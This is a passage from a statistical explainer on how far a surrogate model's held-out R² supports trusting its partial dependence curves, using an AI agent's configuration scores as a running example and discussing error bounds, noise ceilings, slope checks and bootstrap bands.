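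A curve that changes direction may be real. In the same study, predicted fuel mass fell as the wing's sweep angle increased to about 30 degrees, then rose again. The researchers accepted this curve because sweep angle was one of the two most influential variables. Their judgement about the small curves is plausible, but it relies on importance measured in the surrogate itself. A simulator run took only two to five minutes, so it would be quick to vary the tail's shape in a few designs, with everything else fixed, and check whether fuel mass follows the curve.

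The plotting method can also create artefacts. The researchers plotted SHAP values for the uncertainty of the surrogate's predictions. Because SHAP values measure distance from an average, the plot falsely suggested that uncertainty always grew towards the edges of the design space. PDPs on the original scale showed that uncertainty was mostly constant across the range of the less important variables.

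### Lowering accuracy on purpose

These examples show that a poor fit can mislead, but not how quickly explanations get worse as accuracy falls. Liu and Udell tested this in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020), using 25 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and trained models on smaller and smaller samples of the rest, drawing 200 samples at each size. They ranked the features by importance using several combinations of model and explanation method.

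The stability score measured how similar the rankings were across samples, with more weight on the top places. The "trueness" score was the share of samples that gave the most common top three features. The real data had no known correct ranking, but a correct ranking can't occur more often than the most common one, so this share is an upper limit on how often a method is right.

Both scores rose with accuracy. XGBoost with SHAP did best when F1 was between 0.5 and 0.65, and Liu and Udell recommend it for data that are hard to predict. Ranking features by the size of their coefficients in a logistic regression did best when F1 was above 0.8.

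The recommendation for low accuracy is weaker than it looks, because both scores are higher when a method is consistent. A method that ranked passenger ID first in every sample would get a perfect score for that position. Loecher found that SHAP consistently favours features with many values, so some of the agreement at low accuracy could come from a shared bias. Liu and Udell also tested rankings, not curves, and a ranking can stay the same while the shape of every effect changes.

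Their experiment lowered accuracy only by removing training data. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, compared removing data with removing features. They trained random forests on three simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, where 20 independent features had known and steadily increasing weights. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

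Removing cases changed the feature rankings slowly while AUC was above about 0.8 and quickly below that. Removing features, starting with the most important, left the ranking of the remaining features almost intact even at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7. In one dataset, a forest trained on only 10 cases had an AUC of 0.68 and could not clearly separate important features from unimportant ones. A forest trained on plenty of cases but only the 10 weakest features separated them clearly, even though its AUC was lower, at 0.62.

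Removing features did less damage than removing cases in three of the six real medical datasets and more in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. Correlations between real features complicate these results, because removing one feature can change the proper ranking of the others. When Lee and colleagues removed highly correlated features beforehand, the results generally moved closer to those from the simulations.

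A surrogate that scores low because it had too little data is therefore more likely to give misleading effects than one that lacks some important features. To tell these problems apart, Lee and colleagues suggest training on slightly less data. If performance barely changes after a small cut and drops only after large ones, the surrogate probably has enough data but lacks features.

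## How large an error in one curve does a given R² allow?

A false curve makes a surrogate's predictions worse, so a high enough held-out R² can rule one out. Suppose the forest predicts the agent's scores perfectly, except that it adds a false rise with temperature. If that rise has a standard deviation of 3 points, it adds 9 to the mean squared error. The scores have a variance of 100, so R² can't be above 0.91. This limit holds no matter how well the forest captures everything else, as long as the settings vary independently.

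### From squared error to a single curve

Let f be the target, g the surrogate and e = f − g the surrogate's error. Assume for now that the target has no noise, so the agent always gets the same score under the same configuration. Noise would loosen the limit.

A PDP is an average of predictions, and a difference between averages is the average of the differences. If cⱼ is the PDP for feature j, centred by subtracting its mean, then

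cⱼ(f) − cⱼ(g) = cⱼ(e)

The error in the temperature curve is therefore the PDP of e, which is the surrogate's average error at each temperature relative to its overall average error.

The whole error can be split in the same way:

e = mean error + c₁(e) + … + c₆(e) + remainder

The remainder holds errors that depend on combinations of settings. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when features are independent, the centred PDPs are uncorrelated with one another and with the remainder. The variances of uncorrelated parts add up, so

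mean squared error = (mean error)² + Var c₁(e) + … + Var c₆(e) + Var(remainder)

No term on the right can be negative. Dropping the first and last gives the bound:

Var c₁(e) + … + Var c₆(e) ≤ mean squared error = (1 − R²) × Var(f)

If temperature has no effect on average, its true curve is flat and the drawn curve is entirely error. The variance of that error can't exceed (1 − R²) × Var(f), so only a drawn curve with a variance at or below this limit could be entirely error. The limit applies to the combined error variance of all six curves. If it is 70 and two curves each have a variance of 40, either could be entirely error, but not both. When features depend on one another, the errors in the curves can exceed the limit.

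### The agent's temperature curve

The temperature curve has a standard deviation of 3 points, so its variance is 9. The table compares this variance with the allowance at several values of R².

| Held-out R² | Allowance (variance) | Largest wholly false curve (standard deviation) | Could the 3-point curve be wholly false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 | 8.4 points | Yes |
| 0.60 | 40 | 6.3 points | Yes |
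| 0.90 | 10 | 3.2 points | Yes |
| 0.96 | 4 | 2.0 points | No |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.0 point | No |

At an R² of 0.96, temperature must have some effect, but the plotted curve could exaggerate it by up to a factor of three. The plotted curve has a standard deviation of 3 points, and its error can have a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the true curve's standard deviation could be as low as 3 − 2 = 1 point.

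These are worst cases, in which all of the surrogate's error falls in one curve. A forest with an R² of 0.30 has usually missed several effects and interactions, which account for much of the 70% of variance it leaves unexplained. The bound therefore shows that the temperature curve could be false, but it isn't evidence that it is.

The bound also uses the population R², which the team would get from an unlimited number of held-out configurations. An estimate of 0.30 from 100 configurations has a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.45, so the allowance could be from 55 to 85. To be reasonably sure the population R² is above 0.91, the team would need an estimate of about 0.94.

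The bound limits only the average squared error along a curve, so the error at some temperatures can be much larger. If the bound allows an average squared error of 4, a curve could be wrong by 20 points over 1% of the temperature range, so even a very good R² doesn't rule out a false spike.

### When one feature earns most of the score

A surrogate can reach a high R² by getting one strong feature right. Suppose the step limit alone accounts for 90% of the variance. A surrogate that reproduces the step limit's curve exactly and leaves out the other five settings has an R² of 0.90.

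Suppose the true temperature curve is a straight line with a standard deviation of 1 point, so it rises about 3.5 points across the range. If the surrogate's curve is this line upside down, the error in that curve has a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean squared error rises from 10 to 13, and R² falls only from 0.90 to 0.87. A reader would probably find that score reassuring, although the plot shows the effect of temperature in the wrong direction.

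The team would need an R² above 0.99 to rule out a wholly false curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. This supports the aircraft study's decision not to interpret the curves of variables with less than 1% of the total importance, even though its surrogate was very accurate.

### Published bounds

Engineers have studied the same problem using Sobol' indices. A feature's first-order Sobol' index is its share of the output's variance, Var cⱼ(f)/Var(f). To save simulator runs, engineers often calculate the indices from a surrogate.

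This introduces sampling error, from calculating the index on a limited number of points, and a second error from replacing the simulator with the surrogate. *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) separates the two. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) puts limits on the second, but requires a known bound on the surrogate's error at every point, which few types of surrogate provide.

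*Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) bounds the error in a feature's Sobol' index using only the surrogate's average squared error. If the features are independent, the surrogate's index differs from the true one by at most √(1 − R²). At an R² of 0.96, the limit is 0.2, so a feature that accounts for 60% of the target's variance could appear to account for only 40%. Panin also constructs functions that reach this limit, so R² alone can't guarantee a smaller error.

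For a feature whose true index is zero, the limit is much lower, at 1 − R². Panin suggests using this limit as a threshold and concluding that a feature has a real effect if the surrogate's index for it is higher.

Panin's threshold can be stricter than the allowance derived above, because it divides the curve's variance by the variance of the surrogate's predictions instead of the target's, and a poor surrogate's predictions usually vary less than the target. If the forest has an R² of 0.30 and its predictions have a variance of 30, the largest wholly false curve has a variance of 0.70 × 30 = 21, or a standard deviation of 4.6 points instead of 8.4. The 3-point curve could still be false. But if the forest's predictions depended on temperature alone, any R² above zero would mean that the curve was at least partly right.

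In Panin's experiments on two standard test functions, most of the bounds overestimated the actual errors in the indices. The bounds were most accurate for indices close to 0 or 1.

An accurate index doesn't guarantee an accurate curve. Panin gives an example where the target is x₁ and the surrogate is sin(2πx₁), with x₁ between 0 and 1. Both depend only on x₁, so all their indices are identical. But the target rises steadily, while the surrogate rises, falls and rises again. The allowance covers this kind of error because it limits the difference between the two curves.

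Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* that two models' PDPs can't differ at any point by more than the largest difference between the models' predictions. This holds even when features are dependent, but the largest difference has to be taken over every combination of feature values, including those that nobody ran. Held-out R² can't supply that maximum because it averages squared errors over the held-out cases.

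The bound for ALE plots depends on the largest difference between the models' slopes, multiplied by the distance from the left end of the curve. Two models can make nearly the same predictions and have very different slopes, for example if one has small, rapid wiggles. A good R² therefore guarantees less about an ALE curve than about a PDP. The ALE bound doesn't apply to a random forest, because its predictions change in jumps and have no finite slope at those points.

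### Checking one curve against held-out scores

Below an R² of 0.91, the allowance can't settle whether the temperature curve is false, but the team can test the curve directly. For each held-out configuration, it reads the curve's height at that configuration's temperature. It then regresses the actual scores on these heights:

held-out score = a + b × (height of the temperature curve) + error

When the settings are independent, the slope b estimates Cov(true curve, drawn curve)/Var(drawn curve). It should be close to 1 if the drawn curve is right and close to 0 if the curve is an artefact. A slope of 0.5 suggests the real effect is about half the size plotted, and a slope above 1 suggests it is larger than plotted. A negative slope suggests the curve runs in the wrong direction.

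The standard error of b is roughly the standard deviation of the scores divided by the curve's standard deviation and by the square root of the number of cases. Here that is 10/(3 × √100), or about 0.33. A slope of 1 would have a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 1.65, which is good evidence of a real effect even if R² is only 0.30. A slope of 0.5 would have an interval of about −0.15 to 1.15, which is weak evidence either way.

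Weak curves are harder to check. If the curve's standard deviation were 1 point, the standard error with 100 cases would be 1, and the team would need 900 held-out configurations to reduce it to 0.33. The team can also make the estimate more precise by adding the rest of the forest's prediction to the regression as a second predictor, which accounts for much of the variation in scores unrelated to temperature. The standard error for the 3-point curve then falls to about 0.28 if the forest's R² is 0.30, and to about 0.07 if it is 0.96.

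This check adapts a method from economics. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues test predictions of who benefits most from a treatment, such as an incentive to immunise children. They train a model on about half of the participants, then regress the other half's outcomes on the model's predictions in a way that isolates the treatment's effect. The key coefficient is 1 if the model predicts the differences in benefit perfectly, and 0 if the predictions are pure noise or everyone benefits equally.

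Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that researchers who use a single split may unintentionally look for one that supports what they already believe. They repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median coefficient. Their confidence interval runs from the median lower bound to the median upper bound, and they treat it as a 90% interval if each split's interval was 95%. The agent team could do the same with its 400 configurations, refitting the forest and redrawing the curve for each split.

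The check doesn't work on training data. The earlier surrogate predicted meaningless scores from the average in each of ten temperature bands. Regressing the training scores on those averages gives a slope of exactly 1, because the averages were calculated from the same scores. The expected slope on held-out scores is 0.

It is also a mistake to regress the surrogate's own predictions on its curves. Selbæk and Hammer prove that for independent features the best coefficients are all 1, whether or not the surrogate resembles the target. Still, if coefficients other than 1 improve predictions on new cases, the features may depend on one another, although poorly estimated curves can have the same effect.

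A slope of 1 on held-out scores doesn't confirm every detail of a curve. Suppose the drawn temperature curve combines a real rise with a variance of 8 and a false wiggle with a variance of 1. The expected slope is 8/9, or 0.89, which the team couldn't tell apart from 1. A straight line fitted to a curved effect can also give a slope of 1 on held-out scores if it is the best possible straight line.

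Checking several curves raises the risk of a false positive. If all six curves were artefacts, at least one slope's 95% interval would still exclude zero about a quarter of the time.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance also uses held-out outcomes, and for a surrogate without interactions it is closely related to the slope check. Shuffling the temperatures removes any relationship between the curve's heights and the scores, while the predictions vary as much as before. With independent settings, the mean squared error therefore rises on average by

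2 × b × Var(drawn curve)

For the temperature curve, this is 18 if the curve is right and 0 if it is an artefact. The slope is easier to interpret because its target value is always 1.

Interactions make the two checks differ. Suppose a higher temperature helps the agent when the step limit is high and hurts it equally when the limit is low. The PDP for temperature is flat, but shuffling the temperatures makes the predictions much worse. High permutation importance is therefore evidence that the surrogate has learned something real about temperature, but it doesn't confirm the shape of the curve.

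The choice of data matters here too. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Leo Breiman originally proposed shuffling a feature in the training data. If a forest has used a useless feature to memorise noise, shuffling that feature will make the forest do worse on its training data, so the feature will look important.

### Bootstrap bands

Bootstrap bands show how much a curve would change with a different sample of data. Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, refit the model to many bootstrap resamples and recompute its PDP each time. At each feature value, the band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the curves.

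They tried this on 3,000 simulated cases in which four independent features had straight-line effects. The model was a set of boosted decision trees.

| Feature | True slope | Average slope of the PDP | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| x₂ | −2 | −1.55 | 0.51 |
| x₃ | 10 | 8.68 | 1.45 |
| x₄ | 0 | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The bands correctly separated the three real effects from the null one. All three real effects came out too small, partly because the curves flattened at the ends of each feature's range. The weakest effect lost the largest share of its slope, 38%, compared with 13% for the strongest.

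In this simulation the true slopes were all within 1.5 standard errors of the estimates, but that is not guaranteed. A bootstrap band can't reveal a mistake that every refit shares, such as a straight line fitted to a parabola. According to *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a confidence interval that covers the model's error is valid only if the learning algorithm is unbiased, meaning that its average over many training samples is correct. The paper calls this assumption strong and untestable.

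Heiß and colleagues found a large bias even in a carefully tuned XGBoost model, in the simulation with X₁ + X₂²/2 + X₁X₂ and strongly correlated X₁ and X₂. The model's PDP for X₂ had a standard deviation of only about 0.12 across refits to new data, but the average of those curves was typically about 0.39 from the true one. A 95% band based on the variation between refits would extend about 0.24 on either side, so it would miss the true curve over much of the range.

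Panin compared bootstrap error estimates for Sobol' indices with the bound based on held-out error. The bootstrap estimates could be too high with small samples and too low with large ones, because they could shrink towards zero as the sample grew even when the surrogate remained inaccurate. The held-out bound was more conservative with large samples, since held-out error includes bias, but it could be unstable with very small ones.

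Bands are still useful for showing where a curve is uncertain, which a single slope can't do. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* uses a variant of the PDP to plot students' expected maths grades against their Portuguese grades. The bands are wide for Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17, so the true values there could be far from the curve. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between fitted models.

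## Does a low score mean there is no effect?

No. A low held-out R² means the surrogate's predictions miss most of the variation in the target, but a real effect may account for only a little of that variation. The agent's temperature curve has a variance of 9 out of a total of 100, so a surrogate that learned this effect perfectly and nothing else would have an R² of 0.09.

A surrogate can score poorly even when one of its features completely determines the outcome. In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) drew 20,000 random values of X between −0.96 and 1.04, set Y equal to X² without noise, and fitted a straight line. R² was 0.021 because, as X increases, Y falls and then rises by almost the same amount. They were responding to an earlier study of tokenizers, the programs that cut words into pieces for language models.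 That study used linear regression to predict how well a tokenizer's cuts match the structure of a word. It also obtained an R² of 0.021, and concluded that word length and the number of pieces could not explain the difference between two groups of languages. The low score shows only that a linear model of those features predicts badly.

### Why a surrogate scores badly

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. If m(x) is the average outcome among all cases with feature values x, and g(x) is the surrogate's prediction for them, then

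mean squared error = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − g(x))²

The noise variance is the average of (y − m(x))², and the misfit is the average of (m(x) − g(x))². A better surrogate could remove the misfit, but no surrogate can reduce the noise variance without new features.

Lundberg and colleagues wanted to know why hundreds of researchers had failed to predict teenagers' school grades. Those researchers had 12,942 features for each child, all from before the age of 10, and 2,121 children to train on. The best held-out R² was 0.19. Interviews with 40 of the families turned up many causes that the features could not contain. One boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. A girl with a predicted average of 2.71 reported 1.25. The survey had recorded that she felt "not very close"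 to her mother, the lowest available answer, but not that the two fought physically.

The surrogates probably had a large misfit too. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even with 1,000 features, a linear model with all pairwise interactions has 500,500 coefficients, far too many to estimate from a few thousand children.

Noise variance can come from randomness in the target or from missing features, while misfit can come from too little data or from a surrogate that is too rigid or too flexible. Each of these causes has its own test.

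| Cause of the low score | Test | What it means for the effect plot |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation in the target | Run the same configurations again | The curve may be right, but it takes more data to estimate |
| Missing features | Add features and see whether held-out R² rises | The curve may be right if the missing features are unrelated to the plotted one |
| Surrogate too rigid | Try more flexible types of model | Real bends and interactions may be absent |
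| Surrogate too flexible | Compare training and held-out R², then try a simpler version | Wiggles may be noise |
| Too little data | Refit on smaller samples and plot held-out R² against sample size | The curve may be unstable or too flat |

### How high could the score have been?

The team can repeat runs to estimate how much of the error is random. Suppose the agent scores 48 and then 60 under the same configuration. Both runs contain noise, so half the squared difference, 72, estimates the noise variance. The team averages these estimates over many configurations.

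The noise ceiling is the R² of a surrogate with no misfit:

ceiling = 1 − noise variance / total variance

An actual surrogate has an R² of 1 − (noise variance + misfit) / total variance. Subtracting this from the ceiling leaves misfit / total variance. The learnable variance, which is the part a perfect surrogate would explain, is the ceiling times the total variance. Dividing one by the other gives

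misfit / learnable variance = (ceiling − R²) / ceiling = 1 − R² / ceiling

Suppose the team's forest has an R² of 0.30, so its mean squared error is 70. What this implies for the temperature curve depends on how much of the 70 is noise.

| | Noisy agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 65 | 20 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Misfit | 5 | 50 |
| Misfit as a share of learnable variance | 14% | 63% |
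| Largest wholly false curve (standard deviation) | 2.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Could the 3-point curve be wholly false? | No | Yes |

The last two rows use the previous section's worst-case bound, but with the misfit in place of the whole squared error, because random noise in the held-out scores lowers R² without being an error in the surrogate's curves. For the noisy agent, temperature must therefore have some effect, although the plot could exaggerate it almost fourfold. For the steady agent, which has the same R², the whole curve could be an artefact.

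Averaging repeated runs raises R² without changing the surrogate. If the team ran the noisy agent ten times under each held-out configuration and scored the forest on the averages, the noise variance would fall from 65 to 6.5. The forest's R² would rise from 0.30 to 0.72, and the ceiling from 0.35 to 0.84. The misfit would still be 14% of the learnable variance.

Economists use the same ratio to judge theories. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) define a model's completeness as how much it reduces error from a baseline, divided by the largest reduction its features allow. If the baseline predicts the mean, completeness equals R² / ceiling. They found that a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error was 67.38. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences was 24% complete.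 They recommend looking for new features when completeness is high and for a better model when it is low.

### How many repeats does the ceiling need?

A small misfit is hard to measure because it is the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If the team runs each held-out configuration k times, it can estimate the misfit as

misfit ≈ average of (mean of the k runs − prediction)² − noise variance / k

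With two runs of each of the 100 held-out configurations and roughly normal errors, the noisy agent's misfit of 5 would have a 95% interval of about −9 to 19, which is too wide to tell whether the misfit is below 9, the variance of the temperature curve. Ten runs of each configuration would narrow the interval to about 2 to 8. Two runs would be enough for the steady agent, whose misfit of 50 would have an interval of about 33 to 67.

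Each repeat takes a run that the team could have used to test a new configuration. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) studies this choice for noisy simulators. Its method selects each new run by how much it should reduce the surrogate's average prediction error. The paper finds that repeating every setting the same number of times leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the method aims for the best overall fit, so a team that mainly wants to know the ceiling may need more repeats.

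Designers of experiments have long used repeats in a similar way on the data they fit. *MOODE* (2024), a paper on software for planning experiments, describes how to split a regression's squared error into "pure error", which comes from differences between repeats, and "lack of fit". The pure-error estimate of the noise doesn't depend on the fitted function, so researchers can use it even if their model is wrong.

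Neuroscientists face the same problem when they test how well a model predicts brain recordings. They often report correlations instead of R², and the two have different ceilings. For the noisy agent, two runs of the same configuration have a correlation of 35/100 = 0.35 across configurations. This is the ceiling for R², and its square root, 0.59, is the highest possible correlation between predictions and single runs. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that researchers often mistake the correlation between repeats for the maximum achievable correlation, which makes their models look closer to the ceiling than they are.

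Estimated ceilings also have errors. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) estimated ceilings from ten repeats of one story, and some models scored above the estimated ceiling by chance. Maier and colleagues found that common methods can underestimate the ceiling. One method treats every difference between repeats as noise, even when the repeats come from different people whose brains reliably respond differently.

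If the ceiling is too low, the misfit looks smaller than it is, so a false curve could appear to pass the test. Repeats that are too similar cause the opposite error. If the team reused the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the agent might score almost the same each time. The team would then underestimate the noise and blame the surrogate for variation that no surrogate could predict.

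### Randomness or missing features?

The ceiling on a surrogate's fit can be low even when the target isn't random. Once trained, Hemenway and Wolfe's essay marker, DeBERTa, gives an essay the same score every time. But two different essays can have the same values for all 61 features and still receive different scores, and a surrogate that uses only those features has to give both the same prediction. Its ceiling depends on how much scores vary between essays with identical features.

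Fudenberg and colleagues measure this variation with a table that predicts the average outcome in the training data for each combination of feature values. Their method requires many cases per combination, so it works for a few yes-or-no features but not for 61 continuous ones. They suggest relying on cases with similar feature values instead, which requires an assumption about how quickly the outcome changes as those values change.

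When exact repeats agree but cases with the same features don't, the features must be missing something. The team can add features and check whether held-out R² rises. If it doesn't, the team has ruled out only the features it tried. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that researchers should call an outcome unpredictable only relative to the information they have, because a new measurement can turn "irreducible" error into predictable variation. Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding features can also make the surrogate worse, because it has more to learn from the same number of cases.

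The effect of a missing feature on the plot depends on how that feature relates to the plotted one. Suppose the provider updated the agent's language model halfway through the experiment and the team didn't record which version each run used. If the team ran its configurations in random order, the old and new versions are about equally common at every temperature, so the update adds noise but doesn't bias the temperature curve on average. If the team ran all the low temperatures first, the curve would include the difference between the two versions, and even a surrogate at its noise ceiling would give the wrong effect for temperature.

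### When the surrogate falls short of the ceiling

If the ceiling is 0.80 and the forest's R² is 0.30, the surrogate could be much better. A surrogate that is too rigid usually has a low R² on both its training data and held-out data. But very noisy outcomes can also make both scores low, so the team also needs to know the ceiling or try other models. If boosted trees reach a held-out R² of 0.60 on the same data, the original surrogate was missing something the data could support.

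A high training score with a low held-out score usually indicates overfitting, but a random forest almost always shows this gap because its trees fit their training cases very closely. For forests, it is more useful to change the settings and see how the held-out score changes. If held-out R² rises when each tree makes fewer splits, the original trees were too flexible. As before, the team should not use the 100 held-out scores to choose these settings.

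*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a more direct measure of flexibility, called restrictiveness, based on how closely a model can fit synthetic datasets. The team could do something similar by shuffling the agent's scores among the training configurations and refitting the surrogate. If the surrogate fits the shuffled scores almost as well as the real ones, its training R² is no evidence that it has learned anything.

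A learning curve extends the earlier check of training on slightly less data. The team fits the forest to random samples of 75, 150 and 300 configurations, several times each, and scores every fit on the same held-out cases. Average R² values of 0.14, 0.22 and 0.30 would suggest that the score is still rising and more configurations would help. Values of 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30 would suggest that more data of this kind would barely improve the forest. The team should then change the type of surrogate if the ceiling is 0.80, but if the ceiling is 0.35, it has little left to gain unless it adds features.

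These problems can occur together. A forest may be too flexible for 300 configurations and about right for 3,000, so more data and a simpler surrogate might both help. The plot is worth checking again after each change. If the temperature curve keeps its shape while R² rises from 0.30 to 0.60, the team has more reason to believe it. If the curve changes, the earlier version was at least partly an artefact.

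### The case against using R² as a gate

Many statisticians would object to dismissing an effect because of a low R². Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 1,000 people to a treatment, and a regression of the outcome on treatment has an R² of 0.02. The t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, is

t = √(R² × (n − 2) / (1 − R²)) = √(0.02 × 998 / 0.98) ≈ 4.5

If the outcome has a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated effect is 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 4.1. An estimate this large would almost never occur if the treatment had no effect. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference between them is a valid estimate of the average effect even though 98% of the variation has other causes. Those causes make the estimate less precise, and the standard error already accounts for this.

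An effect with a small R² can also be important. In *An (impressive) increase in survival rate from 50% to 60%*, Gelman (2012) shows that a treatment with this benefit explains only 1% of the variance in survival. The teaching page *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a finding by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal that aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack while explaining 0.11% of the variance.

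The psychologist Robert Abelson found an even more surprising case in baseball. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), he calculated how much of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit comes from differences in skill between major-league players. He took the players' true averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025, which gives

0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) ≈ 0.003

Skill therefore explains about a third of 1% of the variance in a single attempt. When Abelson asked students and staff in Yale's psychology department to guess the figure, the median answer was 25%.

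Skill matters in baseball because its effects accumulate. Across 500 attempts, luck largely averages out, and the same differences in skill account for about 61% of the variance in players' batting averages. The forest's R² rose for the same reason when the team averaged repeated runs. Abelson concluded that a tiny share of explained variance can be important if it is reliably above zero and the effect accumulates. He did not expect the share to grow for things that don't accumulate, such as summary measures of personality.

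Hanley (2025) republished Abelson's article with a reply he had drafted in 1986. He thinks there was little paradox to explain. He argues that variance explained is a poor measure for single yes-or-no outcomes, which are hard to predict even when their exact probabilities are known, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example.

There is also a case for paying attention to R² in regression. *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias* (2026) points out that with enough data, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant. In its simulation, significance tests detected a group of weak variables 87–98% of the time, while a rule that required the group to explain at least 5% of the variation selected it only 32.7% of the time. The paper's argument for the stricter rule is that the weak variables added too little to help prediction. That is reasonable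 if the goal is prediction, but a team that can change a setting for free may want even a small improvement. For that decision, an estimate of the effect in points, with an interval, is more useful than R² or a p-value.

### Why the regression argument does not rescue a forest's curve

The t-statistic of 4.5 was computed from a difference between two averages and its standard error. A PDP drawn from a forest has no standard error by default, and the forest may have distorted or flattened the curve, as boosted trees did in the simulation by Cook and colleagues.

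Molnar and colleagues show that a PDP from a single model leaves out uncertainty. They trained a forest on 100 cases, where nine features affected the outcome and one did not. The PDP for the useless feature was one line, with no indication of how far it could be from the truth. When they drew new data and refitted the forest ten times, the curves differed.

A regression slope can also mislead, even when it is clearly different from zero. In the example with Y = X², the slope was 0.076, with a t-statistic of about 21. A reader who took that slope as a description of the effect would expect Y to rise gently throughout, but Y falls over almost half the range. Poelman and colleagues make a related criticism of the tokenizer study, whose highly significant results came from a sample of 23,952 words. Word length and the number of pieces were strongly correlated, so even the signs of the coefficients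 were unreliable.

The agent team can use the regression argument directly, because it drew its temperatures at random. If the true effect is a straight line with a standard deviation of 3 points, a regression of all 400 scores on temperature should show a rise of about 10 points across the range, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 14. The R² would be only 0.09, but the t-statistic would be about 6, which is strong evidence that higher temperatures raise scores on average, even if the forest predicts badly. If the team chose to test temperature because the forest's curve for it looked steep, it should run the regression on only the 100 held-out scores.

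The regression can't confirm the details of the forest's curve. If the PDP dips at a temperature of 0.7, the evidence for the dip comes from the forest, and a low R² is a good reason to doubt the dip. R² is therefore a reasonable test of whether to trust the shape of a flexible surrogate's curve, but a bad test of whether an effect exists.

### Flat curves that hide an effect

Interactions can leave even a correct average curve flat, as in the earlier example where a higher temperature helped or hurt depending on the step limit. Molnar and colleagues simulate an outcome from three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

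Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂ × [X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

The bracket equals 1 when X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The slope for X₂ is therefore −6 when X₃ is negative and +6 otherwise. These slopes cancel on average, so the true PDP for X₂ is flat. The true PDP for X₃ is also flat because X₂ averages zero. Yet the two features together produce nearly 80% of the variance in Y.

A surrogate that adds up a separate curve for each feature can't represent this interaction. Its R² would be at most about 0.2, and it would show an effect only for X₁. Anyone who concluded from the low score and the two flat curves that X₂ and X₃ have no effect would miss most of what determines Y.

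Molnar and colleagues recommend plotting individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves next to the PDP. An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as the analyst varies a feature, and the PDP is the average of all these curves. In their example, a forest's ICE curves for X₂ run in different directions, while its PDP is almost flat. A two-feature PDP, which plots the average prediction for each pair of X₂ and X₃ values, shows that the direction depends on X₃.

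ICE curves also come from the surrogate, so a poor surrogate can show a false spread or miss a real one. To check a suspected interaction, the agent team can regress the held-out scores on temperature separately for high and low step limits. Opposite slopes would support the interaction, but the estimates would be rough because each group has only about 50 configurations.

A claim that a setting has no effect needs its own evidence, including a limit on how large an effect the surrogate could have missed. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (2020) gives a formal test for linear regression. Researchers decide before seeing the data what share of the variance would be large enough to matter, then test whether the features explain less than that. But the test covers only straight-line effects, so with a threshold of 5% it would easily classify the effect in the Y =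 X² example as negligible, even though X determines Y.

The misfit limits how large a missed effect can be, including any curves and interactions. If a surrogate's predictions don't change with temperature at all, everything temperature does to the agent's average score is part of the misfit. When the settings are independent, a misfit of 5 means that the missed effect, including its interactions, has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points. With a misfit of 50, the limit is 7.1 points. A surrogate with an R² of 0.30 can therefore be fairly good evidence against a large effect if the ceiling is 0.35, and very weak evidence if the ceiling is 0.80.

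## Is a high score enough to trust the plot?

A high held-out R² shows that a surrogate predicts its target well on cases like those in the data. The plot can still mislead, even if no leakage has inflated the score and the plotted feature is a strong predictor. The target may not match the real world, the fit may be poor in one part of the feature's range, or the curve may depend on combinations of features that the held-out data don't contain. Other surrogates with the same score may give different curves. Even a correct curve may not show what would happen if someone changed the feature.

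### Fidelity to a model that is itself wrong

Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. For comparison, Eshbaugh fitted a linear model directly to the costs.

| Model | R² against the network's predictions | R² against real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model of the real costs | Not reported | 0.78 |
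| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

To see how the surrogate could do worse on real costs than the direct linear model, let y be the real cost, f the network's prediction and g the surrogate's. Then

y − g = (y − f) + (f − g)

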